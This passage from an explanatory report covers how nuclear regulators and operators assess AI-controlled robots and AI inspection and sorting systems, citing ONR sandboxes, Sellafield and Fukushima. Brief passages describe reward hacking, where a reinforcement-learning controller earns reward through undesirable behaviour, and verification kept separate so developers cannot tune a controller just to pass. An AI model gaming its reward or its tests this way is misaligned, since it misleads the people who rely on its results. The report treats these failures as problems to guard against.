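Industrial robots with AI components may run for many hours, and the group thought this experience could support a modest reliability claim as part of production excellence. However, ONR and the Environment Agency advise operators to assume that existing training data is inadequate when an AI system moves to a new operation, unless they can show otherwise. Thousands of hours in a car factory would therefore be weak evidence of how reliable the same AI would be in a glovebox.

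### Stronger walls and simpler checks

For autonomous work, the most important engineering change would be for the operator to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. If the arm can't break the wall, the operator doesn't need to explain in the safety argument why the AI might drive the arm into it. Inspectors also prefer protection that, like a wall, works without power or moving parts. As alternatives, the group discussed a weaker arm and a design in which the arm could not strike the containment.

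The tools make the calculation harder. A push of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram sack, produces a pressure of 40 kilopascals when spread over 50 square centimetres. The same push through a point of one square millimetre produces 200 megapascals, 5,000 times as much. An operator would have to consider every tool the arm might pick up, including by mistake.

A strong wall also doesn't prevent a dropped container or a chain reaction. The group suggested that designers break each task into small steps and have a conventional program, without AI, confirm every movement to catch bad ones inside the box. Participants preferred this to a check on the arm's overall position. A position check could miss an arm that starts and finishes in permitted places but sweeps through a row of containers on the way. The relay in Safe-ROS, which replaces a robot's speed command with zero after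 a stop order, is a simple version of the same idea. A glovebox would need a more complicated program because whether a movement is safe depends on what the arm is holding and what else is in the box.

Other monitors would check the results of the work. If the arm produces more dust or waste than expected, something may be wrong even though each movement looked acceptable. The group thought that an operator might be able to justify the product instead of the process. That could be a good way to check quality, but the extra dust appears only after a bad movement, so such a monitor couldn't prevent the first one.

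The group working on the defect-finding software added that training an AI to notice a failed camera or lamp would be hard, and they wanted conventional protection against such failures. In a glovebox, the operator would also need a way to replace a broken camera or other safety component without opening the containment.

### A safe state and time to decide

People would still design, configure and install the autonomous system, but they should have to operate it only if the AI fails. The system should then go into a safe state automatically, show the fault clearly, and give the operator enough time to decide whether to reassess, recover or repair it. A remote supervisor who hasn't been steering the arm may need minutes to work out what has happened, so a safety argument that relied on them to stop a swinging arm within half a second would be weak.

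A safe state is harder to find for the arm than for the pond robot, which can stop its propellers. An arm that loses power while holding a container may drop it, so it might need brakes and a gripper that hold without power. ONR and the Environment Agency also mention a slow mode, which would suit a task that is dangerous to abandon halfway.

They recommend introducing AI in phases. One note from the sprint describes an AI that first learns from the operator, then works under supervision, and finally works autonomously. Each mode needs its own hazard analysis. For example, an AI that assists the operator might push back at the wrong moment, whereas an AI working alone might pick up the wrong object.

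Operators should begin by distrusting the AI and challenging its output. The group on defect-finding software expected this to be difficult, because people tend to trust technology and an operator may eventually have to justify overruling the AI. If that becomes normal, the human check will weaken as the AI gains authority.

### Tests at the site

A supplier normally tests equipment at the factory before delivery. The group thought that some of this testing might have to take place at the nuclear site for an AI-controlled arm. Small changes in light or temperature, or a worn motor, can alter the AI's performance. The training data also contains assumptions about such conditions, and the operator would have to reproduce those conditions in the real glovebox.

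*MANIGUARD* (2026), a recent laboratory study, gives some support to this caution. It compares three AI models controlling a robotic arm, in simulation and on a real arm, across four matched settings with 30 runs per model in each. Success rates in simulation and on the real arm agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation for rates of safety violations was only 0.09. Simulation was a poor guide to how often mistakes would happen, but the type of mistake carried over, as when one model knocked an object over before opening a drawer in both simulation and reality.

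Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of any rate. But the success rates agreed despite equally small samples, so sample size probably doesn't fully explain the difference in safety. The experiment compares simulation with a laboratory, not a factory with a nuclear site, but it shows that a test can predict whether a robot will do its job without predicting how safely it will do it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives an example that would be serious in a glovebox: outside the simulator, an arm may still place objects accurately but exceed its force limits.

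The sandbox group wanted the AI's behaviour monitored after the tests at the site, in case it drifted as equipment aged. The group also found a possible gap in good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems in use.

### Self-learning and the site licence

The group recommended that operators freeze the AI model by locking down its algorithms and controlling every modification. It also recommended managing the training data with the same care, because small changes in the data can greatly alter performance. Systems that learn continuously might serve as an aid with no safety role, but participants thought an operator probably could not justify them for any safe operation.

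Self-learning could make two of ONR's standard licence conditions harder to meet. Condition 22 covers modifications and experiments on existing plant, and Condition 24 covers operating instructions. A controller that retrains itself has arguably modified the plant without anyone assessing the modification, and instructions written for its old behaviour may no longer fit. The group identified similar difficulties with two conditions in the Environment Agency's permits. It concluded that self-learning may challenge the current guidance, but not that either regulator's rules prohibit it.

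Adelard reached a similar view in a 2026 study. The operator of a continuously learning system would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. This support is not fully independent, because Adelard also wrote the sandbox's mock safety cases.

Participants in the sprint had hoped that the arm would become faster and produce less waste as it learned. If the software were locked, those improvements would have to wait for an approved update.

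The findings contributed to work on a joint paper by ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper considers how to manage AI according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. In May 2026, ONR reported on a later sandbox it had run on computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2026).

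### A safety case for an early glovebox design

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland, Boden and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate team's safety case for an early design of an AI glovebox. The team used SACE, the University of York's method for building safety cases for autonomous systems, and offered the result to ONR's sandbox as an example. In *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, slides from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, Hume (2024) calls the work the first of its kind.

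*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of the method. The method has eight stages, shown here with invented examples for a glovebox arm.

| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | Define what the robot may decide, and where | The arm sorts loose objects under fixed lighting |
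| Hazardous scenarios | Find decisions that could cause harm | It mistakes a sealed container for scrap |
| Safe operating concept | Set limits that prevent the harm | It may not squeeze an unidentified object |
| Safety requirements | Turn the limits into requirements for the design | Grip force stays below a set value |
| Design | Justify the design choices | A force sensor sits in the gripper |
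| Hazardous failures | Find dangerous failures in that design | The sensor sticks at a low reading |
| Operation outside the context | Recognise the boundary and reduce the risk beyond it | A lamp fails, so the arm stops |
| Verification | Show that the robot meets the requirements | Engineers test the grip in the real box |

The resulting safety case covers the robot both inside and outside its intended context. If a lamp fails, for example, the team must show that the arm will recognise the change and remain sufficiently safe. Stating that the arm works only in good light isn't enough. The team also has to justify how it defined the context and which hazards it listed, because even a sound argument gives no protection if it addresses the wrong hazards.

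Defining the context is likely to be hard in old gloveboxes. Some at Sellafield are up to 60 years old and may still contain contaminated pipework, cables and sharp objects, according to *RrOBO*, a government account of a robotic arm at work in one of them. Identifying the hazards is also difficult. Participants in the sandbox sprint asked how to carry out a conventional failure analysis on AI, which can fail in more ways than ordinary equipment.

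SACE also requires someone to decide first what "sufficiently safe" means. Hawkins and colleagues say this may be "extremely challenging", partly because the robot's new risks must be weighed against its benefits. For a British nuclear operator, the ALARP test and ONR's risk limits provide much of the definition, but the operator would still have to compare the dose that technicians avoid with the new chance of a breach.

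The glovebox project shows that engineers can apply SACE to an early design. Two of its six authors, Richard Hawkins and Matt Osborne, also wrote SACE, so it was not an independent test of the method. A safety case for an initial design also doesn't show that a finished arm would be safe. SACE covers only the work before a robot enters service, so it doesn't deal with the drift and ageing that worried the sandbox group. It also leaves machine-learning components to a companion method.

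### A learned arm controller at York

The companion method is AMLAS, which the university published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages, from setting the scope of the safety argument to putting the model into use. The team repeats earlier stages if the model fails its tests. AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which people label examples with the right answer.

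A York project that began in 2024 tried to extend it to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The project's controller moved a robotic arm meant to clear out old gloveboxes. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a laboratory mock-up with an industrial arm, a two-fingered gripper and a camera on either side. The team printed imitation fuel pellets and built a makeshift glass wall to cause visual problems. The controller could practise in a simulated copy of the mock-up.

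The team studied how each of the arm's functions could fail, then looked for hazards from the learned controller. They used the results to derive safety requirements, such as identifying and placing objects correctly, handling them safely, and not damaging the glovebox. This work would support a future safety case, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025), but it was not permission to use the arm.

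The hazard analysis assumed that someone would disentangle the objects beforehand, that nobody would correct the arm by hand, and that safety would depend entirely on the autonomous system. These strong assumptions let the team study the controller without relying on other protection. A real operator following the sandbox findings would instead want to base most of the safety argument on the walls and conventional checks. Loose cables in an old glovebox might also be hard to disentangle without a person or another robot.

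To use a simulator, Imrie and Stefanakos would also have to show in the safety case that its physics is accurate and that the simulated box resembles the real one. Imrie also favours testing a system until it fails, because the results help to show that its developers understand its behaviour.

The team published an adapted method in July 2025 in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), but demonstrated it on a simulated delivery vehicle instead of the arm. The method separates the people who develop the controller from those who verify it. The developers are not allowed to see the verification plan, so they can't tune the controller to pass. This gives some of the independence that ONR expects from its second leg.

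In the demonstration, the vehicle had to avoid an obstacle, limit its time in unsafe zones, and reach a goal before its energy ran out. The verification team tested it in 500 random starting layouts, then in 250 where it began close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
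| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Model checking had not revealed this weakness. The simplified mathematical model that the team built from 5,000 further runs satisfied all three requirements. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should reconsider the training and test plans.

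The tests leave the true rate of reaching the goal uncertain. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would score 60.8% or better in about 11% of such 500-run tests, and one with a true rate of exactly 60% would score 57.6% or worse in about a quarter of the 250-run tests. For time in unsafe zones, a reviewer would want to see how many missions exceeded the 20-step limit, because the average could be 15.5 steps even if many did.

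Reinforcement learning can also produce reward hacking, in which a controller earns a high reward by behaving in an undesirable way. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger the goods it carries. Imrie and colleagues suggest one remedy, overriding the controller's output with a predefined safe action, much like the conventional movement checks proposed in the sandbox. They planned to repeat the demonstration with a physical vehicle. As of June 2025, AMLAS had also yet to be applied more comprehensively to the glovebox arm.

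## Robots that have worked on nuclear sites

Most of the best-documented robots at Sellafield, at Dounreay in Scotland and at Japan's damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant followed a person's steering or a preset program, and very few chose their own routes. For example, in 2023, the year of the sandbox, Sellafield Ltd tested a robotic arm in a glovebox that a person controlled remotely.

One possible reason these robots won approval is that safety didn't depend on them, because a wall, a lock or a valve protected people whatever the robots did. The best evidence for this comes from Fukushima, where Japan's regulator published its reasons for approving a robotic arm. The British accounts come mainly from operators and developers and don't give a regulator's reasoning. ONR may not have made a separate decision on every robot, because a British operator can authorise many lower-risk changes under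 its own procedures.

### Four machines from British operators

Luckcuck (2019), in *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics*, describes the four machines that operators brought to a workshop in Manchester in April 2019.

| Machine | Task | What it does by itself | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASCOT, UK Atomic Energy Authority | Maintain the inside of a fusion reactor while it is off | Returns to a "home" position | People stay outside the reactor |
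| Laser cutter, National Nuclear Laboratory | Cut radioactive material in experiments | Plans a cut between two points that the operator picks | Locks keep people out, and the laser fires only towards a reinforced plate |
| Laser cutter, Sellafield Ltd | Cut up contaminated waste and put it in a drum | Plans its cuts from a scan and can run them from start to finish | People stay out, and a "fuse curtain" cuts the power if the laser strays |
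| Glovebox arm, Atomic Weapons Establishment | Handle radioactive material | Nothing | Limits on access, and controls that stop the arm from breaching the box |

Only MASCOT was clearly in regular use. Both laser cutters were still under development, so they show what operators thought they could justify, not what anyone had approved. MASCOT is a pair of arms that copy an operator's movements and let the operator feel the forces on the grippers. It takes a team of five to run, according to *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021). Automating it would create a new hazard. Heat and other forces can warp the inside of the reactor, and a program that relied on the old shape could drive an arm into the wall.

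The laser cutters fit the idea that safety did not depend on the robot. The fuse curtain works the same way whether the laser strays because of a bad scan, a software fault or a loose clamp, so an error in the planned path should stop the job. The glovebox arm fits less well because, although it makes no decisions, its control system is meant to prevent the operator from accidentally pushing a powerful arm through the box. Participants pointed out that engineers had designed such containment with human strength in mind.

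Most of the operators made no safety claims for software and assumed that it would fail. The evidence they proposed was mainly demonstrations, such as showing that a containment survives a blow from the robot. Luckcuck considers this distrust of software a barrier to autonomy and recommends adding well-verified software to the physical protection as a further layer. Some in the industry also believed that operators did not want autonomous robots and that ONR would not readily permit them. These beliefs seemed to have stalled development until shortly before the workshop.

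### Robots with a human driver

The Sellafield glovebox arm worked inside a containment sleeve. In the 2023 demonstration, operators used it to move equipment, take swabs, clean surfaces and scan for radiation, Nuclear Engineering International reports. In November 2024 they used the robotic system to help decommission a redundant glovebox. World Nuclear News' *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield* adds that, after months of design and off-site testing, the system worked in two gloveboxes without any loss of containment. Sellafield has more than 700 gloveboxes, so operators may still find unexpected problems in others.

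Sellafield Ltd introduced Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, in stages, beginning with a three-day trial in 2021. Sellafield Ltd's *Robotics in the Spot-light* (2021) describes Spot's first shift in a contaminated area. The robot wore a protective suit, and radiation protection staff checked it before it left the site. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* lists the later steps: demonstrations beside working plant, a first job in a highly radioactive area in 2023/24, and a trial in 2025 in which the driver sat outside the site boundary.

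To try out a new swabbing tool, the site's remote technology group sent Spot into a restricted area where blue chalk stood in for contamination, so a mistake would have spread only chalk. Software turned an operator's hand movements into commands for the robot's arm, according to *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*. This gradual approach gave Sellafield Ltd evidence about the robot's mobility, sensors and radio link, but much less about autonomous decisions, because the company mainly describes Spot as a remotely operated machine.

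Other robots have worked where a breakdown would be harder to deal with. In March 2018 a thin, jointed robot became the first mobile robot to enter part of a Sellafield reprocessing plant that had been sealed for years, according to *MIRRAX* (2022). It scanned the area as it drove forward, and the team later built a three-dimensional map from the data. At Dounreay, a small vehicle called Lyra explored a 140-metre ventilation duct under a corridor between laboratories, according to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester robots cleaning up the world’s trickiest nuclear sites*. It measured radiation and took swabs with a small arm. The duct was too small and too contaminated for people, so nobody could have gone in to retrieve the vehicle.

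Hawes's *Robotic Inspection for the Nuclear Industry* lists retrieving robots among the major challenges, along with building robots that workers can decontaminate and reuse. A person steering a robot by hand can also get it stuck and lose it.

### CARMA, a robot that plans its own route

The robot with the most documented autonomy is CARMA, which the University of Manchester built to survey floors for contamination. Hawes calls it the first fully autonomous robot on the Sellafield site and dates its work in a contaminated area there to May 2019. Its successor, CARMA II, weighs 25 kilograms. An operator marks out an area on a screen, and the robot drives itself along a survey path, avoids obstacles, skips points it can't reach and returns when its battery runs low.

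The main danger is that the robot's wheels pick up radioactive dust and spread it around the room. *CARMA II* (Nouri Rahmat Abadi, West and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to prevent this. A radiation probe sits about 25 centimetres in front of the robot's body. When the probe detects too much alpha or beta radiation, the robot backs up one metre, marks the patch on its map and plans a way around it.

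This works only at low speed. If d is the distance from the probe to the wheels and t is the time between readings, the speed v must satisfy

v < d / t.

Since d is 0.25 metres and the robot takes one reading a second, it must stay below 0.25 metres a second. The team set a limit of 0.2 metres a second. At that speed the robot covers 20 centimetres between readings, which leaves 5 centimetres, or a quarter of a second, to react. At its top speed of one metre a second, it could drive over a patch before the next reading. An operator can also stop the robot with a button on it or a wireless button at the control desk.

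In laboratory tests with simulated sources, CARMA II reversed and drove around the alpha contamination. It also kept further from a gamma source, which cut its total gamma exposure by 13% in one test. The tests showed that the method can work, but did not measure how often it fails.

An early prototype also surveyed an area at Sellafield with known contamination and correctly mapped one patch. The later version worked in two drum stores, one with low radioactivity and one with high. Staff had already surveyed both stores, so they could compare the results, according to BEC Business Cluster's *Robot’s mission to detect radioactive contamination is success*. The developers announced these deployments in February 2025 and were still making adjustments before a wider release.

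CARMA II therefore relies on software for a protective function, keeping contamination off its wheels. Choosing stores that people had already surveyed limited how much depended on that software, because staff knew where the contamination was and a missed patch would not have misled them. In routine use, a missed patch could matter more, because workers might walk through an area that the robot had reported as clean. Radiation protection staff still interpret the maps, but the maps don't show patches that the probe missed. An operator would need to know how often the robot misses contamination before letting its surveys replace human ones.

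### What Japan's regulator asked about

Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026) reports that they contain 880 tons of debris. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), needs approval from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority to change its plan for the site. By law, the authority cannot approve a change if it finds the plan inadequate to prevent a disaster.

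In February 2021, the Nuclear Regulation Authority approved TEPCO's July 2018 application to send a long, folding arm into the containment vessel of Unit 2 through an existing opening. The arm would cut away obstacles and survey the inside. The authority's review, *特定原子力施設に係る実施計画の変更認可申請（2号機原子炉格納容器内部の詳細調査）に係る審査について* (2021), is mostly about preventing radioactive dust from escaping. The arm would be housed in a sealed box with double seals at the joints and monitors to detect escaping dust. If the box leaked, workers would quickly pull the arm back, close a valve behind it and seal the leak. They would rehearse beforehand and begin with short jobs while watching the dust level. TEPCO estimated that cutting the obstacles would expose a person at the site boundary to 0.0008 millisieverts in a year.

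That approval did not cover removing debris, which needed a second approval in February 2024. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *特定原子力施設に係る実施計画の変更認可申請（２号機燃料デブリの試験的取り出し）に係る審査書* (2024), the arm would remove at most 3 grams at a time. A chain reaction would take about 30 kilograms of such fuel, and 3 grams gives off too little heat to need cooling. The two reviews have twelve headings between them, on subjects such as seals, dust, workers' doses, fire and earthquakes, but none covers the arm's control software.

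Eleven days after the second approval, TEPCO applied to use a different device because bolts on the hatch had seized and deposits behind it might block the arm. TEPCO's *Unit 2 Telescopic Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval Device* (2024) proposed a telescopic pipe, a type of device that had already reached the right area in earlier surveys. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *テレスコピック式試験的取り出し装置の設置に係る審査上の主な論点* (2024) listed four main issues: how much debris the tool could pick up, whether the seals would hold while the pipes slid through them, how workers would open the box without spreading contamination, and how large their radiation doses would be. Doses mattered more than before because the pipe, though simpler, was less automated than the arm and needed more work by hand, which exposed people to more radiation.

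The regulator did ask about reliability where a safety limit depended on the equipment. The crew would limit how much debris they took by using a camera to judge the size of each piece. At a meeting recorded in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *福島第一原子力発電所における実施計画の変更認可申請（2号機テレスコピック式試験的取り出し装置による試験的取り出し）に係る面談* (2024), officials told TEPCO to explain the method, the criteria and the camera's reliability.

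TEPCO's trial retrieval of fuel debris at Fukushima began in August 2024 and soon stopped because of an assembly error. The American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024) reports that the trial resumed in September but stopped again when cameras failed. TEPCO restarted in late October and got the first debris out in November. A second round in 2025 brought the total to about 0.9 grams. The failures delayed the work but did not lead to a reported release, because the crew could stop whenever they lost their view.

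### Getting a 22-metre arm back out

TEPCO then returned to the arm, which is about 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes. In places it has only one or two centimetres of clearance as it passes through the opening. The arm follows movement programs rather than choosing its own path. According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), staff wrote the programs and checked them on full-size mock-ups, and operators run them while watching camera pictures and a virtual model.

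The valve can't close while the arm is in the way, so getting the arm out matters for safety. TEPCO monitors the current in the joint motors so that it can withdraw the arm before a fault gets worse. If the tip fails, workers can cut it off and recover the rest. If the whole arm is stuck, they may have to cut it away, which TEPCO says would take a long time. In tests, the arm could return to its box without any working cameras, guided by the control program and the virtual model. If the cameras did fail, closing the valve would depend partly on that software, although workers could still try to seal a leak from outside.

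Successful mock-up tests did not rule out a fault on site. Staff had replaced the joint drives and tested the reassembled arm at a separate test centre, but in a check at Fukushima in July 2026, the brake on one joint failed to release. The brake locks when the power is off, which is a sensible safe state for a heavy arm, but a brake that stays locked could prevent the arm from folding up to leave the reactor. The valve was still closed and the arm was outside the reactor, so TEPCO could investigate without having to get it out first. The arm entered on 2 October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The work should take about half a year, and TEPCO expects to start collecting several grams of debris with the arm in 2027.

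### How far safety depended on the robots

These robots had some safety functions. The Fukushima arm has to leave before a valve can close, the camera helped to limit the amount of debris, and CARMA II has to keep its wheels clean. But if one of them failed, other protection or the small possible harm limited the consequences. The Japanese reviews directly support this as a reason for approval, since they rely on seals, small quantities and the option of stopping. The British cases are consistent with it, but the published accounts don't show that it was the reason.

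None of the accounts gives a measured reliability figure for a robot's own decisions. But most of these robots made few decisions, so their approval is weak evidence of whether a regulator would accept good evidence of reliable autonomy. CARMA II comes closest to a test, but it operated where people already knew the answers. Anderson and Dennis also acknowledged a gap where autonomy itself would have to provide the safety function.

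That gap may eventually matter at Fukushima. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO planned to set up a consortium in 2026 to develop AI-controlled robots for the clean-up. Candidates include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. The regulator has yet to approve such a robot. TEPCO intends to begin removing debris in bulk from Unit 3 in the 2037 financial year. At that scale, TEPCO could no longer argue that each load was too small to start a chain reaction or need cooling, so the regulator would have more reason to ask how the robot decides what to pick up.

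## AI for waste sorting and weld inspection, and how regulators grade its risk

A machine that sorts nuclear waste has to recognise each item to put it in the right place. In a second regulatory sandbox, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, ONR examined how an operator might justify using AI for this kind of recognition. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed using AI to inspect welds, while Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services proposed using it to measure and sort waste.

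Like the 2023 sandbox on the glovebox arm, this one could not approve anything. ONR expects a separate, independent team to make any later decision. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the participants found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. Whether any proposal is safe enough would depend on its detailed design.

All the proposals used frozen models trained, or to be trained, on labelled examples to do a single task. This makes them easier to check than most AI. An expert can look at a picture of a weld and judge whether the AI was right, but a generative model that does many jobs is much harder to check.

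### Clearing weld films

Radiographers examine radiographic films of welds for pores, wormholes and places where the metal did not fuse, because such defects could let radioactive material leak. In the proposed system, one AI component would flag films with defects and clear the rest. Another would label each defect as acceptable or needing action. A qualified radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but check the cleared films only periodically.

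The target is the industry's current standard, which is to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence. By the formula for failure-free trials, the AI would have to find 29 such defects in a row. If it missed one, it would have to find 45 out of 46. The defects would also have to vary, since finding 29 pores would show little about the AI's ability to find poor fusion. The target applies to the two components combined. If one finds 95% of actionable defects and the other correctly labels 95% of those, together they catch only just over 90%.

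Real defects are scarce because manufacturers make few bad welds, so developers may need artificial examples or films from other industries. The developers of this system trained and tested their models on images of each type of defect but none of normal welds, so their test can show how often the AI finds defects but not how often it would flag a sound weld and cause needless work.

Sampling the cleared films would catch few of the AI's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 films include 20 with an actionable defect, and the AI finds 18 of them. A radiographer who checks one in 20 of the cleared films has about a 10% chance of seeing either of the two missed defects. If the AI missed 10 of the 20 instead, the chance of seeing at least one would still be only 40%. Sampling at this rate would reveal a decline only after several thousand films.

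Holding the AI to the same standard as people also overlooks a difference in how they fail. One radiographer may miss a defect that a colleague would have noticed, but a single model used on every weld in a power station will tend to miss the same kind of defect everywhere. Having a person read every film too would help, but would probably remove much of the expected saving, which is about £20 million for a typical new power station according to ONR's report.

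### Measuring how runny sludge is

Sellafield Ltd has to decide how much radioactive sludge to put in each storage skip, which depends partly on how easily the sludge flows. The proposed AI would analyse video of sludge drops, tracing the edge of each drop as it deforms. Established formulas would convert the change in shape into an estimate of the sludge's strength. The system would then advise a qualified person, who would decide how far to fill the skip.

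The provisional target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. This is less lax than it sounds if the operator uses the middle of the three readings, because two correct readings guarantee that the middle one is correct or lies between them. If the AI is right about each drop with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least two readings out of three are right is

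3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With an illustrative p of 90%, the chance of getting at least two of three drops right is 97.2%. With a p of two thirds, it is only 74%, so a system that is right about two drops in three on average would fail to get two right in about a quarter of sets. The errors may also not be independent, since a dirty camera lens or an unusual batch of sludge could spoil all three readings.

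Nobody had yet produced the training data when ONR reported. The developers would probably film materials of known strength being dropped on a test rig. They would then have to show that real sludge behaves enough like those materials for the results to apply to it. ONR's report cites a Sellafield Ltd estimate that the technique could save £100 million to £500 million.

### Sorting 1,000 items of waste

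British operators separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste, which is less radioactive and cheaper to store and dispose of. People now pick out specific items by eye, and a gamma detector checks their radioactivity. According to ONR's report, this method sends no items to the wrong place. An AI would replace the visual step, and a conventional gamma detector would still check the items it identifies. The operators want to sort waste faster without making more errors, but the AI currently detects only about 80% of the items it should.

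Suppose, only for illustration, that a batch contains 1,000 items, of which 100 are intermediate-level waste. Suppose also that the AI wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 and that the gamma detector never makes a mistake.

| What the AI does | Items | Gamma check? | Where the items go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags intermediate-level waste | 80 | Yes | Intermediate-level, correctly |
| Flags low-level waste by mistake | 45 | Yes | Low-level, correctly |
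| Overlooks intermediate-level waste | 20 | No | Low-level, wrongly |
| Passes over low-level waste | 855 | No | Low-level, correctly |

The gamma check corrects all 45 false alarms, but even a better detector would catch none of the 20 misses, because those items never reach it. The low-level waste then contains 920 items, of which 20 (2.2%) don't belong there.

ONR's report describes the system as part of defence in depth. The gamma detector provides a second layer of protection against false alarms, but the AI is the only layer in the sorting step that guards against missed items. Catching an item the AI misses therefore depends on whatever checks the operator makes later.

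The operator could put all 1,000 items through the gamma detector. This would find the missing 20 but take eight times as many checks as the 125 in the example. The operator could instead make the AI flag items more readily. If it then flagged 99 of the 100 targets and 270 other items, the operator would need 369 gamma checks and would still miss one target. Participants in the sandbox discussed this trade-off between missed items and false alarms, and wanted operators to settle it when they write the system's requirements.

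A target of zero errors is also hard to verify. If workers had handled 10,000 intermediate-level items without a mistake, that would show only that the true error rate was below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. ONR's report doesn't say how many items the existing record covers. An operator would need that number to decide how much evidence is required to show that the AI matches the record.

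### When the model, the setting or the controls change

A frozen model can still become unreliable if the waste, the camera or the lighting changes. Planned upgrades can also make a model unreliable. The participants recommended a method for judging whether a change affects the inputs, the model's behaviour or any safety function that depends on it. They did not think every change should require the operator to validate the whole system again. A new camera on the sorting line, for example, would probably need new detection tests, but a new colour for the operator's display might not.

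The supplier of an AI component may refuse to disclose the training data, or may change the software in a way that undermines the operator's safety argument. ONR's report recommends settling these matters early in a contract, because the operator remains legally accountable. The operator also needs staff who understand AI well enough to challenge the supplier's claims, and such people are scarce in the nuclear industry.

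Using a model for a new purpose requires a fresh assessment, although the operator can reuse general lessons from the first use. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) had already given a similar warning in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They give the example of a model that watches for fire in an auxiliary building. An operator might want to use it in a room full of safety equipment, but that room may have conditions that were absent from the training data. The regulators raise the same concern about moving a weld-inspection model to another kind of metal.

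The sandbox participants also suggested that operators start with strict controls, measure the AI's false alarms and misses during early operation, and then remove any control that proves unnecessary. Operators would have to plan for this when they design the facility, so that they can change the controls later.

This plan is difficult to apply to waste sorting because an operator can count the AI's misses only by checking items the AI did not flag. To show with 95% confidence that the AI misses less than 1% of targets, the operator would need to see it find 299 in a row. If one item in ten is a target, the operator would have to check about 3,000 items by another method, whether or not the AI flagged them. An AI that detects 80% of targets would probably miss one of the first few. If the operator stops checking unflagged items after the AI passes this test, it can no longer count the AI's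 misses.

People's skills may decline too. A radiographer who no longer reads most films gets less practice at finding subtle defects, but must still find them when the AI is uncertain or out of service. The participants wanted the safety argument to cover this long-term loss of skill as well as the AI's performance when first deployed.

### A grid with four boxes

The 2024 paper also offers a way to decide how much scrutiny an AI system needs. The three regulators, ONR, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), rate each system on two scales: how serious its failure would be and how much it does without a person.

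| | AI informs or advises people | AI acts, with a supervisor or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could seriously affect safety or security** | People can check the output before using it, and the checks must be robust. Example: help with designing or maintaining a safety system | People may not have time to check, so the AI must work properly or sturdier systems must limit the harm. Example: AI-optimised control and protection |
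| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | The operator may have more freedom | People have less time to step in, and the operator must keep the model up to date |

In the top row, the main difference is how much time a person has to check the AI's work. A person can study an AI's proposal for maintaining a pump before anyone works on it. If an AI is adjusting a reactor's controls, a person may be able to check each adjustment, but not quickly enough to stop a bad one.

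The weld system is hard to place in the grid. A missed defect could be serious, but a film can wait days for a person to check it. That would put the system at the top left, where the regulators want a robust process for verifying any output. Checking a small sample of the cleared films would hardly provide one. The AI would still make the final decision on most of those films, as if the system belonged at the top right.

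Systems on the bottom row can also create risks that are easy to overlook. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe an AI that studies maintenance records and recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine isn't a safety system, but with less maintenance it might shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown could force the reactor to shut down too, which would put extra demands on the equipment that protects the reactor.

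Like the participants in the 2023 sandbox, the regulators know of no way to measure an AI component's reliability and would not rely on testing alone. They suggest using the simplest technology that can do the task, with conventional equipment to keep the AI's outputs within safe limits.

The three regulators are also willing to weigh benefits against risks. For a glovebox, they suggest that the risk of an AI damaging the containment might be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid. This fits the findings of the 2023 sandbox if the glovebox walls can withstand the robot's arm, but would be hard to justify otherwise. The paper is neither guidance nor a set of requirements, and a system that one regulator accepts may not satisfy the other two.

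### Whether anyone would notice a failure

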